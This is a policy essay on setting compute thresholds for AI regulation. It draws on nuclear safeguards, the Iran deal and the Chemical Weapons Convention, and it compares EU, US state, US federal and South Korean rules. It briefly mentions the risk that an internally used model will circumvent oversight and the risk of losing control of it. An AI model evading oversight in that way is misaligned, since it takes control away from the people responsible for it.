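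South Korea's duty to report applied to amounts of material far smaller than a bomb requires. Its safeguards agreement obliged it to report the uranium metal used in the laser experiments, the locations of those experiments and the solution containing plutonium. Depleted uranium that the IAEA had exempted from safeguards also became reportable once researchers used it in some early laser tests. The accounting records for the plutonium experiment also wrongly listed the fuel assembly as an unirradiated discard.

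On 26 November 2004, the IAEA's Board concluded that the quantities "have not been significant" but that, given the nature of the work, the failure to report it was "of serious concern" (IAEA, 2004). It welcomed South Korea's cooperation and corrective action, and did not refer the case to the Security Council. This was arguably lenient towards a country that had denied the work for years, but by then inspectors had interviewed scientists, taken samples and sealed the dismantled equipment. None of these steps settled the matter in North Korea's case.

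A reporting duty that starts at milligrams is justified because an early experiment, though harmless in itself, is the first sign that someone is acquiring a skill. The IAEA can judge whether the next experiment is larger only if it knows about this one. South Korea's government said it had not known about the experiments either. About 14 scientists took part in the laser work, and only the institute's president had authorised it. A state can't report what its laboratories keep from it, so a low reporting threshold needs to bind the laboratory as well as the government.

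### Staged research in the Iran deal

Negotiators who want to halt a programme, rather than just monitor it, have to decide whether research must stop too. Fred McGoldrick, a former US State Department official, addressed this question in *The DPRK Enrichment Program* (2003), which considered how North Korea might freeze its enrichment work. He thought a freeze would ideally cover all research, development and testing, along with purchasing, manufacturing and plant construction. But he thought North Korea might agree to stop building a plant and still insist on testing and assembling centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium.

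The 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six world powers, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, included a compromise of this kind. A single centrifuge does very little, so operators connect many of them in a cascade. The deal's first annex allowed Iran to keep 5,060 of its oldest model, the IR-1, enriching uranium at its main plant for ten years. For the newer models, it specified how far tests with uranium could go in the same period:

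- the IR-5, as a single machine;
- the IR-4, as a single machine and in a cascade of up to ten;
- the IR-6 and IR-8, as single machines, then in small and intermediate cascades, with tests of up to 30 machines starting after eight and a half years.

Iran could run centrifuges with uranium for research at only one site, the Pilot Fuel Enrichment Plant at Natanz. There, it had to use welded pipes that remixed the enriched uranium from the IR-6 and IR-8 cascades with the depleted uranium. Engineers could therefore measure how well the machines worked at pilot scale without building up a stock of enriched uranium. The time limits also slowed their learning.

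The deal treated reprocessing more strictly. Iran agreed to do no reprocessing or reprocessing research for fifteen years, apart from processing irradiated targets to make isotopes for medicine and industry. It needed approval from a commission of the parties to build hot cells of 6 cubic metres or more. The Additional Protocol uses the same threshold, but requires states only to describe the manufacture of such cells, not to seek permission. A ban on reprocessing research was probably easier to agree than a ban on centrifuge research because Iran already had thousands of centrifuges but no reprocessing plant.

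The deal no longer operates. The United States withdrew in May 2018, and Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019. In April 2021 Iran started enriching uranium to 60 per cent at the Natanz pilot plant, using cascades of IR-4 and IR-6 centrifuges. Weapons usually use uranium enriched to about 90 per cent, but most of the work needed to reach that level is done before 60 per cent. Britain, France and Germany brought back UN sanctions in September 2025, which Iran, Russia and China rejected as invalid. In October Iran declared that the deal's restrictions had ended.

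The staged limits on centrifuges were much easier to verify than a promise to do only research, because inspectors can count machines and check welded pipes. But the limits did not stop Iran from later using its pilot plant to produce highly enriched uranium. As Iran's research advanced after 2019, European governments complained that the knowledge it gained was irreversible. Engineers still know how to build a cascade after their country has dismantled one and shipped out its uranium.

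### Small plants under a cut-off treaty

The Conference on Disarmament, the main multilateral forum for disarmament negotiations, has had a mandate since 1995 to negotiate a fissile material cut-off treaty, which would ban the production of plutonium and highly enriched uranium for weapons. Talks on the text had still not begun when Podvig wrote in 2016. One open question is which facilities inspectors would visit. *Verifying a Fissile Material Cut-off Treaty* (Kile and Kelley 2012) describes a choice between a country's entire nuclear fuel cycle and a limited core of facilities and activities.

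The simplest argument for inspecting only big plants and leaving small ones alone is cost. IAEA scenarios from the 1990s ranged from about $40 million a year for the least intrusive version to about $140 million for comprehensive checks, when the agency's whole safeguards department spent less than $70 million. Supporters of a narrower treaty can also argue that a state with a large arsenal gains little from a few hidden kilograms.

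However, that argument weakens as arsenals shrink, and it never applied well to states with few weapons or none. By the earlier calculation, even a plant a thousandth the usual size could supply about a bomb's worth a year. A size exemption would also encourage a state to build several small plants.

Podvig discusses two narrower proposals, based on the type of output instead of its amount. One would exempt a reprocessing plant that cannot produce weapon-grade plutonium. Podvig replies that inspectors would have to study the design in detail to establish that the plant qualifies, and return periodically to check that nobody had altered it. The other would exempt plants whose process leaves the plutonium mixed with other elements, such as the pyroprocessing method that South Korea has been developing. Podvig answers that operators can reconfigure virtually any reprocessing facility to produce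 separated plutonium.

He would have states declare every relevant facility and then vary the level of checking, with none completely exempt. This seems the better solution for small plants too. Declaring a pilot plant puts little burden on its owner, and the treaty organisation can decide how often to visit once it has seen the design. Shea describes the IAEA as already adapting its methods to whether a reprocessing plant is small, medium or large, so inspectors have some experience of taking size into account without using it to decide which plants are covered.

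### The Chemical Weapons Convention's numbers

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has the clearest numerical separation between laboratory and pilot scale. Its Schedule 1 lists the chemicals it controls most strictly, including the nerve agents sarin and VX, sulfur mustard and the toxin ricin. States can still make them for research, medical, pharmaceutical and protective purposes, where "protective" means defence against chemical weapons, such as testing masks and antidotes.

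The convention's Verification Annex allows a country to hold no more than 1 tonne at any time, and to acquire no more than 1 tonne in a year, for all permitted purposes combined. Below these limits, the duties depend on where the work happens, what it is for and how much a site makes.

| Type of site | Limit | Permitted purposes | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | Less than 100 g a year | Research, medical, pharmaceutical | No declaration or routine inspection |
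| Other approved facility | More than 100 g and up to 10 kg a year | Research, medical, pharmaceutical | State approval, declaration, inspection |
| One facility for protective work | Up to 10 kg a year | Protective | State approval, declaration, inspection |
| Single small-scale facility | Within the national 1-tonne ceiling | All four | State approval, declaration, inspection, limits on equipment |

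The laboratory exemption does not cover protective work in any quantity. Such work often takes place in military laboratories, where outsiders would find it hardest to tell defence from preparation for attack. A state must declare a new site in any of the other rows at least 180 days before the site starts operating, and report its past and planned production each year.

The convention also limits the equipment at the single small-scale facility. No reaction vessel may hold more than 100 litres, and all the vessels above 5 litres may hold no more than 500 litres in total. The production lines must not be set up for continuous operation. An inspector can measure a vessel on any day of the year, whereas checking annual output requires records. The equipment limits also make it harder for a state to switch quickly from permitted research to military production, because using small vessels and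 working in batches restricts how much a plant can make in a week. A limit on computing clusters would similarly supplement a limit on training runs.

Annual limits also avoid the weakness of the 15-gram batch. If the same numbers applied to plutonium, a laboratory restricted to 100 grams a year would need 80 years to collect 8 kg. A facility making 10 kg a year would need less than ten months, which is a good reason to declare and inspect it. The limits apply to each site, so a state could run many laboratories that each make just under 100 grams a year, but their combined output would count towards the national limit of one tonne.

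Even quantities within these limits are dangerous. A hundred grams of VX contains thousands of fatal doses, and a tonne of it is a weapon. The convention limits states to types and quantities they can justify for permitted purposes, and the thresholds look like rough estimates of what different users need: grams for a university chemist, kilograms for a larger programme. They work because chemists with honest purposes rarely need more. The thresholds are round numbers a factor of one hundred apart, which suggests they were chosen more for convenience than for toxicological reasons.

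### Does the comparison with compute work?

Mid-scale AI training resembles a pilot plant in that developers use experiments at this scale to choose an algorithm and a mix of data before they pay for a large run, and the same teams then carry out that run. MIRI's draft treaty, which requires approval between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, treats this range much as nuclear rules treat a pilot plant. Its thresholds also differ by a factor of one hundred, as the convention's do, although this is presumably a coincidence.

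The plutonium from 534 batches can go into one container and make a bomb, but separate training runs don't add up this way. A developer who completes 534 separate runs of 10²² FLOP has used 5.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than the estimate for DeepSeek-R1, and is left with 534 small models and no known way to combine them into the model that a single run of that size would have produced. The important exception is a run that continues from where an earlier one stopped, so a rule has to count the two as one run. The argument for capping a laboratory's total stock has no direct equivalent for separate experiments.

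Small runs do add up to knowledge. A developer who has trained a hundred small models knows a good deal about how to train a large one, and can pass the method on in a paper or through an employee who changes jobs. The Iran deal is a closer parallel here than the batch limit, because its centrifuge schedule was meant to slow learning. As a counterpart to mixing enriched and depleted uranium, a regulator could let a developer run an experiment on condition that it deleted the model afterwards. But checking deletion is much harder than checking a welded pipe, because someone could have copied the model file first.

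A plutonium plant must keep running to supply more bombs, so closing it late still prevents some from being made. But a developer needs to train a model only once and can then run as many copies as its chips allow. A regulator who discovers a forbidden training run after it has finished may therefore have little left to prevent. This is a reason to require notice or approval earlier for AI than the nuclear cases alone would suggest.

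The significant quantity has no equivalent in FLOP either. The 8 kg figure for plutonium is partly a convention. Shea explains that it allows for processing losses and for the cautious weapon design of a state that has never tested one, but it rests on physical properties that don't change. The compute needed for a given ability falls as methods improve, and two models trained with equal compute can differ widely in ability. Negotiators could set the safeguards exemption for plutonium at one kilogram knowing that this was an eighth of a significant quantity, but nobody can say what fraction of the compute needed for a dangerous model 10²² FLOP represents.

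Some of these differences matter less if the rule is modelled on the Chemical Weapons Convention instead of reprocessing law. The convention does not define a quantity below which a chemical is harmless, and its thresholds depend on what legitimate work requires. A drafter could likewise set the lowest compute threshold above what most academic projects use. The comparison is weak because very few people need a kilogram of sarin for any honest reason, while many organisations want larger models for ordinary commercial purposes. A need-based threshold would affect little legitimate chemistry, but in AI it could stop a lot of useful work, and developers would press for a higher one every year.

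Supporters of the nuclear precedent can fairly point out that governments have accepted rules under which they leave small research alone, collect information about larger research and restrict production equipment. The Korean cases also show why notice should begin early and why a regulator should look at a site's capacity rather than its name. These lessons don't depend on the fact that small amounts of plutonium can be combined into a larger one.

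Critics have a good case against borrowing more than this. Inspectors found two particles from an experiment about fifteen years after it took place, but a finished training run leaves no such residue. The parties to the Iran deal could name the centrifuge models that mattered because there were only a few, whereas AI researchers change their methods constantly. A ban at pilot scale is defensible when one small plant can make a bomb a year, but it needs a separate justification in AI because most models trained at the middle scale have been harmless so far.

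A drafter therefore has to say which danger the middle tier is meant to address. If the concern is that a mid-sized model might itself be dangerous, the regulator needs to test the model and can use notice of the run to identify which models to test. If the concern is that mid-sized runs prepare the way for forbidden ones, the finished model is less important evidence, and the regulator would need to know the experiment's purpose, what larger run the developer planned to base on it, and how much computing capacity the developer had ordered. The order is the hardest of these to misstate, because a company that is only experimenting has little reason to buy the chips for a run a hundred times larger.

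## What current AI laws require at each tier, and how they exempt research

The compute thresholds in force in late 2026 trigger duties such as documenting a model, assessing its risks, publishing information about it and reporting accidents. None of them forbids a training run or requires a regulator's approval before one starts. Lawmakers spare research from these duties in different ways. The European Union looks mainly at whether a model has reached the market. US states look at the size of the run and the developer's revenue, and New York also exempts universities.

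The EU's rules are in its AI Act and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). California passed the first of three similar state laws in September 2025 (full text archived in AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025). New York followed with the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (New York State Senate), and Illinois with the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315 (Illinois General Assembly). South Korea set its threshold in a decree that took effect in January 2026. In the US federal government, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 used compute thresholds, but President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 uses a capabilities test instead.

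| Rule | Threshold | Duties triggered | Treatment of research | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Above 10²³ FLOP (indicative), plus the ability to generate language, images or video | Documentation, information for companies that build on the model, copyright policy, summary of training data | Excludes research, development and prototyping before release | In force since August 2025 |
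| EU AI Act, systemic risk | Above 10²⁵ (a presumption) | The duties above, plus testing, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity | Same | In force since August 2025 |
| Executive Order 14110 | Above 10²⁶; above 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Reports on training plans, security and test results | No exemption, but only companies had to report training | Revoked January 2025 |
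| California SB 53 | Above 10²⁶; more duties above $500 million in revenue | Incident reports and a report at release; large developers also publish a safety framework and report on internal use | No exemption | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Same as California | Similar, plus a disclosure statement from large developers | Exempts academic research at accredited colleges in the state | Takes effect January 2027 |
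| Illinois SB 315 | Same as California | Similar to New York, plus a yearly independent audit of large developers | No university exemption; sharing a model for research is not deployment | Takes effect January 2027, with some duties from 2028 |
| Executive Order 14409 | Classified test of cyber capabilities | None; developers can volunteer early access | No exemption | In force since June 2026 |
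| South Korea's AI Basic Act | At least 10²⁶, plus two other criteria | Risk management, incident response, documents for the ministry | Covers those who develop and provide AI | In force since January 2026; no fines in the first year |

### Two thresholds in the European Union

The AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks, but sets no compute threshold in that definition. The Commission added one in guidelines published two weeks before the duties began to apply on 2 August 2025. As a rough guide, a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or produce images or video from text. A draft earlier that year had set the threshold at 10²² FLOP. The higher threshold excludes runs that cost between about $10,000 and $600,000 at the rental rates given earlier, an amount a university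 group can often afford.

Under the guidelines, a model trained only to transcribe speech is not a general-purpose model because it does one narrow task, even though it generates text and may have used more than 10²³ FLOP. A model below that threshold can also count as general-purpose if it is unusually versatile. A developer near 10²³ FLOP therefore has to consider what its model can do as well as how much compute it used, which makes the rule fairer but harder to apply before training.

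A provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build the model into their own products, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the first two duties.

Article 51 of the Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk, roughly a risk of large-scale harm across the EU. The provider must also test the model, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and cyberattack. It also loses the open-source exception. The provider can try to rebut the presumption. The Commission can also designate a model below 10²⁵ FLOP on other grounds, such as its number of users, so a smaller developer may still face these duties.

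The Commission can change the 10²⁵ figure by a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, without reopening the AI Act. The Commission proposal that led to the 2026 amendments known as the Digital Omnibus was mainly about postponing duties for high-risk uses of AI and did not change this figure. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) still lists it as in force in September 2026. The 10²³ figure is easier to change because it appears only in the guidelines, which are not binding law.

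Three provisions of the Act exempt research. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A separate article exempts research, testing and development until a model or system reaches the market or enters service, but this does not cover tests in real-world conditions. Both exclusions are temporary, and neither depends on motive, so companies developing commercial products qualify as well as university researchers. The third provision can last for the life of a model, but it covers only models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development.

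The temporary exclusions cover a great deal of computing, probably including most of what OpenAI uses outside its final training runs. But they only delay some requirements. Technical documentation must describe how the developer trained the model, so a company that expects to sell a model needs to keep records during the exempt period.

The Act is less clear about models that a company uses heavily but never sells. According to its preamble, a developer that builds its model into a product on sale has placed the model on the market. The preamble excludes models used purely for internal processes, provided those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A model that writes most of the code for a company's products might well be essential. Ansari cites a legal study by Pistillo which concludes that the Act applies to internally deployed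 systems with only narrow exceptions, and adds that the practical side of those duties is undeveloped. A developer therefore can't safely assume that an unreleased model is exempt once staff rely on it.

### From a federal order to three state laws

Executive Order 14110 required companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations to the federal government, including planned runs, along with how they protected the model and what their safety tests found. The threshold was 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as the genetic codes of viruses. A specialised biological model can be much smaller than a leading chatbot and still be dangerous if misused. The order made no exception for models that companies did not intend to release. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025.

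California and New York use the order's 10²⁶ figure, although the order is no longer in force, and the law firm McDermott's note *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* points out that the Illinois threshold mirrors it. None of the three states kept the order's biological threshold. Their laws apply to foundation models, which they define as trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. A specialised biology model would therefore probably fall outside all three laws, however much compute it used.

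The states sort developers by compute and then by revenue. Anyone who has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, or has started a run intended to exceed that, is a "frontier developer". Frontier developers must:

- publish a short report when they release a model, covering matters such as its intended uses and any restrictions on them;
- report critical safety incidents, which include a loss of control that injures someone;
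- make no materially false statements about catastrophic risk, which the laws define as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident.

A frontier developer is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. It must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and summarize its risk assessments in the report at release. It must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally, normally every three months.

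California gives a developer 15 days from discovery to report a critical safety incident, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. All three shorten the deadline to 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Illinois also requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, it is the first state to do so.

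New York and Illinois both prohibit a large frontier developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. This is the closest any of the three comes to requiring a licence, but the statement identifies only the company, its owners and its contacts, not the training run it is planning.

The revenue test in California's SB 53 reflects the legislature's stated aim of tracking the most advanced systems without burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. The legislature also acknowledges that these companies' models may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation. New York's law originally measured what a developer spent on compute. According to the National Law Review, Governor Kathy Hochul secured an agreement to replace this measure with the revenue test, to match California.

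Revenue is a convenient test because companies already keep audited figures, but it is a poor guide to danger. A new company could raise $1 billion from investors, spend $300 million on a run above 10²⁶ FLOP and have almost no sales. It would have to report incidents but not publish a safety framework. The penalties for failing to publish or report cover only large frontier developers, so this company would not face them. A large developer risks up to $1 million per violation in California, and up to $3 million for repeat violations in the other two states.

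### Three answers on universities

New York's law exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state to the extent that they do academic research on AI models. It also exempts Empire AI, a consortium that provides computing for research in the state. California has no such exemption, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* points out. SB 53 does set up a process for designing CalCompute, a public computing cluster that would preferably belong to the University of California. This part of the law takes effect only if the legislature funds it.

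Illinois has no university exemption either, but its bill defines a "person" who can be a frontier developer as an individual, a company or another *nongovernmental* organisation. On a literal reading, this includes a private university but not a state university doing the same research. Under the bill, giving a model to a third party primarily for research is also not deployment, so a developer can share a model with outside scientists without having to publish a report at release. The equivalent clauses in California and New York mention development and evaluation but omit the word "researching".

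For now, these differences matter little, because very few universities could pay for a run above 10²⁶ FLOP. The compute threshold alone therefore exempts nearly all academic work. If a university did cross it, the revenue test might not exempt it, since many research universities take in more than $500 million a year. A private university in California that exceeded both thresholds could have the same duties as a large AI company.

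New York's wording would be hardest to apply to joint projects. Suppose a university there and a company trained a frontier model together, as Imperial College London and Thomson Reuters did on a much smaller scale with the model Thomson. The university would be exempt to the extent that its part was academic research, but the company would not be, and the law does not explain how to divide a single run between them. If a university instead trained a model as research and later transferred it to a company, the company would have a good argument that it had never trained a frontier model, at least until it trained this one further. The National Law Review reports that an earlier version of the exemption had a condition, but the amended text has none.

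### A capability test instead of a compute threshold

Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), contains no compute figure. It gives federal agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring AI models' advanced cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency then determines the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that the order treats AI as both a strategic asset and an emerging means of attack, which is presumably why the test measures cyber capabilities and not, for example, biological ones.

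Designation creates no duty, but developers can ask the government whether a model under development qualifies. They can also give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and help choose those partners. The order states that nothing in this section authorises mandatory licensing or advance clearance of new models.

The main advantage of a capability threshold is that the government measures something it worries about. A fairly small model trained intensively on security problems might be better at breaking into computer systems than a much larger general one, and a capability threshold can identify it. The threshold also doesn't become outdated as training methods improve.

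A classified test does badly on all the criteria California sets for its own definitions. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to review those definitions every year and consider whether developers can determine their status before training, how simple the determination is, and whether outsiders can verify it. Nobody can run a classified test on a model that doesn't exist yet, and developers and outside researchers can't check the result unless officials choose to share it. These problems are tolerable in a voluntary scheme, where a wrong designation does a developer little harm, but would be serious in a rule that imposed fines or stopped a training run.

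The order does not distinguish between universities and companies, or between research and commercial models. If a model can do sophisticated hacking, the developer's reason for training it does not affect the designation. The order is therefore little help to anyone drafting a research exemption from a mandatory rule.

### South Korea's three-part test

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. The EU's duties for models with systemic risk had begun to apply five months earlier, although *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026, Korea Herald) describes South Korea as the first country to establish formal safety requirements for frontier AI. South Korea's draft enforcement decree covers systems that were trained with at least 10²⁶ FLOP of cumulative compute and that meet further criteria set by public notice (Chambers, *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement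 Decree of the AI Framework Act*).

Eichen's *A Window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* lists the other criteria, which are that the system must be state of the art and could have widespread and significant effects on life, safety or fundamental rights. The paper makes the common mistake of giving the compute threshold in operations per second, but the decree sets it as a cumulative total of operations.

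Because a system must meet all three criteria, the Korean test narrows over time without anyone amending it. A model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP might be state of the art one year but not two years later. This avoids burdening developers who are catching up, but it also releases a model from the rules once better ones exist, even though that model is no less capable of harm than before.

A developer that meets the test must set up a risk management programme covering the system's whole life and a team to respond to incidents. Staff who are independent of the development and business teams must assess the risks. The developer must report safety incidents to the science ministry within 24 hours and submit documents on its safety measures within three months of determining that a system qualifies. Fines can't exceed 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the ministry has promised not to impose any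 for the first year. For a company that can afford a run above 10²⁶ FLOP, the ministry's power to inspect and order corrections is likely to matter more than the fines.

According to Eichen, the Act has no exemption for universities. But it defines an AI developer as someone in the AI business who develops *and provides* AI, so a university that trains a model and keeps it to itself would seem to fall outside the definition, as would a company whose model nobody else uses. The draft decree also waives some transparency duties for systems used solely for internal business purposes, but Chambers describes this as an exception to the transparency rules, not the safety rules. A company that provides other AI products might therefore struggle to argue that its internal frontier model is exempt from the safety rules.

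### The same three runs under each rule

Three hypothetical runs show how much the choice of exemption matters:

- A university trains a general-purpose language model with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, at a cost of about $6 million to $28 million.
- A company with more than $500 million in revenue trains an internal prototype with just over 10²⁶ FLOP and never releases it.
- A start-up with modest revenue trains a general-purpose model with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about as much as the estimate for GPT-4, and sells access to it.

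The prototype has to be just over 10²⁶ FLOP because a run of exactly that size would meet South Korea's compute test but not the US states' tests. The table assumes each developer is active in the relevant jurisdiction. It includes MIRI's draft treaty for comparison.

| Rule | University, 5 × 10²⁴ | Internal prototype, just over 10²⁶ | Start-up's product, 2 × 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | No duties during research; basic duties possible after public release | No duties while it is only a prototype; systemic-risk duties possible if the company comes to rely on it | Basic and systemic-risk duties |
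| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | No report | Report, starting at the planning stage | No report |
| California SB 53 | No duties | Safety framework, internal-use summaries, incident reports | No duties |
| New York RAISE Act | No duties | As in California, plus a disclosure statement | No duties |
| Illinois SB 315 | No duties | As in New York, plus audits | No duties |
| Executive Order 14409 | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary |
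| South Korea's AI Basic Act | No frontier safety duties | Unclear; probably none if the company provides no AI to others | No frontier safety duties, but labelling rules for generated content |
| MIRI's draft treaty | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |

While the university keeps the model for research, it has no duties in the EU, because the model has not reached the market. It also has none in California, New York or Illinois, because the model's training compute is one-twentieth of the states' threshold. If the university puts the model online for anyone to download, it still has no duties in those states, but it may have placed a general-purpose model on the market in the EU.

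Whether the Act applied would depend on whether the release was part of a commercial activity, which even a free release can be, and whether the university had developed the model solely for scientific research. A university that restricted the licence to research would have a better case for exemption. If the Act did apply, an open-source licence would reduce the duties to the copyright policy and the summary of training data. The extra work would be modest for a project costing millions of dollars, but it could be an unpleasant surprise for a team that had finished training without recording where its data came from.

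The laws differ most on the internal prototype. Under the AI Act, it can remain exempt as long as it really is a prototype, even though it used ten times the compute at which the EU presumes systemic risk. The US state laws make no such exception. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts the run, and a large frontier developer has to describe how it will protect unreleased models and manage the risk that a model used internally will circumvent oversight. Because the prototype isn't released, the company doesn't have to publish the report required at release.

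Where a model is developed and run matters more if it is unreleased. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* argues that the state laws cover any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states, and so in effect every major developer in the world. But an internal prototype has no such users. New York's law applies only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state, so a company could keep a prototype outside the law's scope by developing and running it entirely elsewhere.

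The start-up's product, by contrast, is subject to the heaviest duties in the EU and to none of the state laws. This is mostly because the EU's threshold is ten times lower, not because of how the laws treat research. If the states lowered their threshold to 10²⁵, the start-up's revenue would still be too low for the safety framework requirement to apply, but it would have to publish a report at release and report incidents. The AI Act makes some concessions to small companies, but low revenue doesn't exempt them from the systemic-risk duties.

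### Why the exemptions differ

The EU's approach follows from its history of regulating products. The AI Act is largely a law about what companies may put on the European market, and its preamble says that it should respect freedom of science and not undermine research and development. Exempting work before release also lets developers try ideas without consulting lawyers about each one. If a model can harm members of the public only when they use or encounter it, they lose little protection when regulation waits until release.

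That assumption is weakest for the most capable models. Someone could steal an unreleased model, or staff could give it access to important systems and lose control of it. The developer also chooses the release date, so it largely controls when the regulator gets involved. Under nuclear safeguards, by contrast, a state must send the IAEA preliminary information on a new facility as soon as it decides to build one. Order 14110, which required companies to report planned training runs, was closer to this approach than the AI Act's research exclusions are.

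Exemption by size avoids these problems because a developer cannot change the size of a run by describing it differently or postponing a launch. It is also simple for academics to apply, as long as the threshold stays well above what they can afford. But it treats every run below the threshold as harmless, however the model is used. In California, a developer has no frontier duties for a 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP product with a hundred million users, but has several for an experiment five times larger that is never released.

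New York's exemption for universities is easy to administer in simple cases and respects their traditional freedom to choose research topics. Universities also publish much of their work, so the public may learn about it without a special report. But a dangerous model is equally useful to a thief whether it was stolen from a university or a company, and university networks are often more open. The case for exempting universities is weak for duties meant to prevent theft or reveal accidents. It is stronger for paperwork about products, since most university research never becomes a product.

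A law can therefore use different exemptions for different duties. SB 53 already partly does this. It requires a frontier developer to publish information for users only when it deploys a model, but to report a critical safety incident even if the model never leaves the company. The EU could keep its research exclusion for documentation and copyright while ending it for cybersecurity and incident reports above 10²⁵ FLOP. The company with the internal prototype would then have to secure it and report any serious accident, while a university training a model with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP would have no new duties.

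## Placing the thresholds and moving them as methods improve

The computer scientist Sara Hooker objected in 2024 that neither the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP nor the 10²⁶ in President Biden's executive order had a clear scientific justification. Erben and colleagues, replying in a study for the EU's Joint Research Centre, agreed that regulators should explain how they choose a number. Regulators can base a threshold on the level of ability that would be dangerous, the size of the largest current models, the cost of a run, or what inspectors can detect, and each basis leads to a very different number. Better training methods are a reason to lower some of these thresholds over time, while bigger training budgets are a reason to raise others.

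### Starting points for a number

MIRI explains why nobody can yet use the most direct approach, which is to work out how much computation a dangerous model would need and set the threshold a little below that. Developers can use scaling laws to predict, from small test runs, how well a larger model will predict text. But a regulator would also have to know what level of ability goes with that prediction error, and whether tests of the ability reflect what people could do with the model in the real world. Both steps are unreliable. The scaling laws also assume that algorithms and data stay the same, but both are improving quickly.

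A threshold based on the largest current models avoids this problem. A regulator could set it at a tenth of the largest known training run, for example, and raise it whenever someone completes a larger one. The regulator wouldn't need a theory of danger but would need a trustworthy figure for the largest run, and outside estimates are least reliable for the largest models.

Most people understand cost more easily than FLOP, but cost is harder to define. Erben and colleagues put a run of 10²⁵ FLOP at roughly $7 million, while the rental rates used earlier give $12 million to $56 million. A law would have to specify which prices to use, especially for companies that own their chips. A threshold fixed in dollars would at least rise in FLOP as computation got cheaper. Epoch AI's growth rates, fivefold a year for compute and 3.5-fold for cost, imply that a dollar buys about 1.4 times as much computation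 each year. The threshold would therefore double in FLOP about every two years, though the largest runs would grow 25-fold in that time.

Inspectors can detect large training runs more easily than small ones, which usually favors a higher threshold. MIRI notes that a run of 10²⁶ FLOP on 100,000 chips is much more noticeable than one of 10²⁴ on 1,000 chips. A commenter on the copy of MIRI's post on the forum LessWrong thought enforcement should be a central consideration. If 10²⁰ FLOP (about 27 hours' work for one H100 chip) were enough to build a superintelligence, a ban at that level would be very impractical to enforce, so the commenter wanted a plan that didn't depend on one. The difficulty of enforcement is a good reason not to rely on very low thresholds, but it doesn't make the runs above them any safer.

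### The ten or twenty most advanced models

Erben and colleagues advise raising the EU's threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP and using it to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They think 10²⁵ takes in too many older models that probably pose no systemic risk. Under their approach, the regulator first decides how many models it can examine properly, then estimates how large the biggest training runs will be during the next review period and sets the threshold to match.

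The threshold has to rise regularly. At current growth rates, the largest runs double in size about every six months, so a regulator that reviews the threshold twice a year should allow for one doubling between reviews. If tests keep showing that models above the threshold are low-risk, Erben and colleagues would take this as a sign that the threshold is too low.

Erben and colleagues considered tying the threshold automatically to the largest run but saw several drawbacks. Developers could not be sure which side of the threshold a planned run would fall on. A leading company could move the threshold for everyone by announcing a huge run or by keeping one quiet. An automatic link would also miss smaller models that catch up through better methods. They prefer a permanent expert body that follows the field continuously, with reviews twice a year. It would publish projected thresholds in advance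 so that the rules don't change partway through a training run, which typically takes two to six months.

This is practical advice for a regulator with a small staff, and it doesn't require knowing where danger starts. Its weakness is ranking models against each other. The thirtieth-best model of 2028 may be more capable than the best model of 2025, yet it would get no automatic scrutiny. The EU can tolerate this better than most jurisdictions because the Commission can also designate a smaller model individually.

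### How many models will cross each threshold

Whether a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would select 10 to 20 models depends on how fast the number of large training runs grows. Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast this up to 2028 in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*. They projected the world's total AI compute, with median growth of 4.1-fold a year, and assumed that 40 per cent of it would go on training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 per cent after that. They then divided this share among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023, when models within a factor of ten of the year's largest typically used about 90 per cent of training compute. The table gives the median of 1,000 simulations and the range of the middle 90 per cent.

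| Models | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10²⁵ FLOP, total by year's end | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| Above 10²⁶, total by year's end | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
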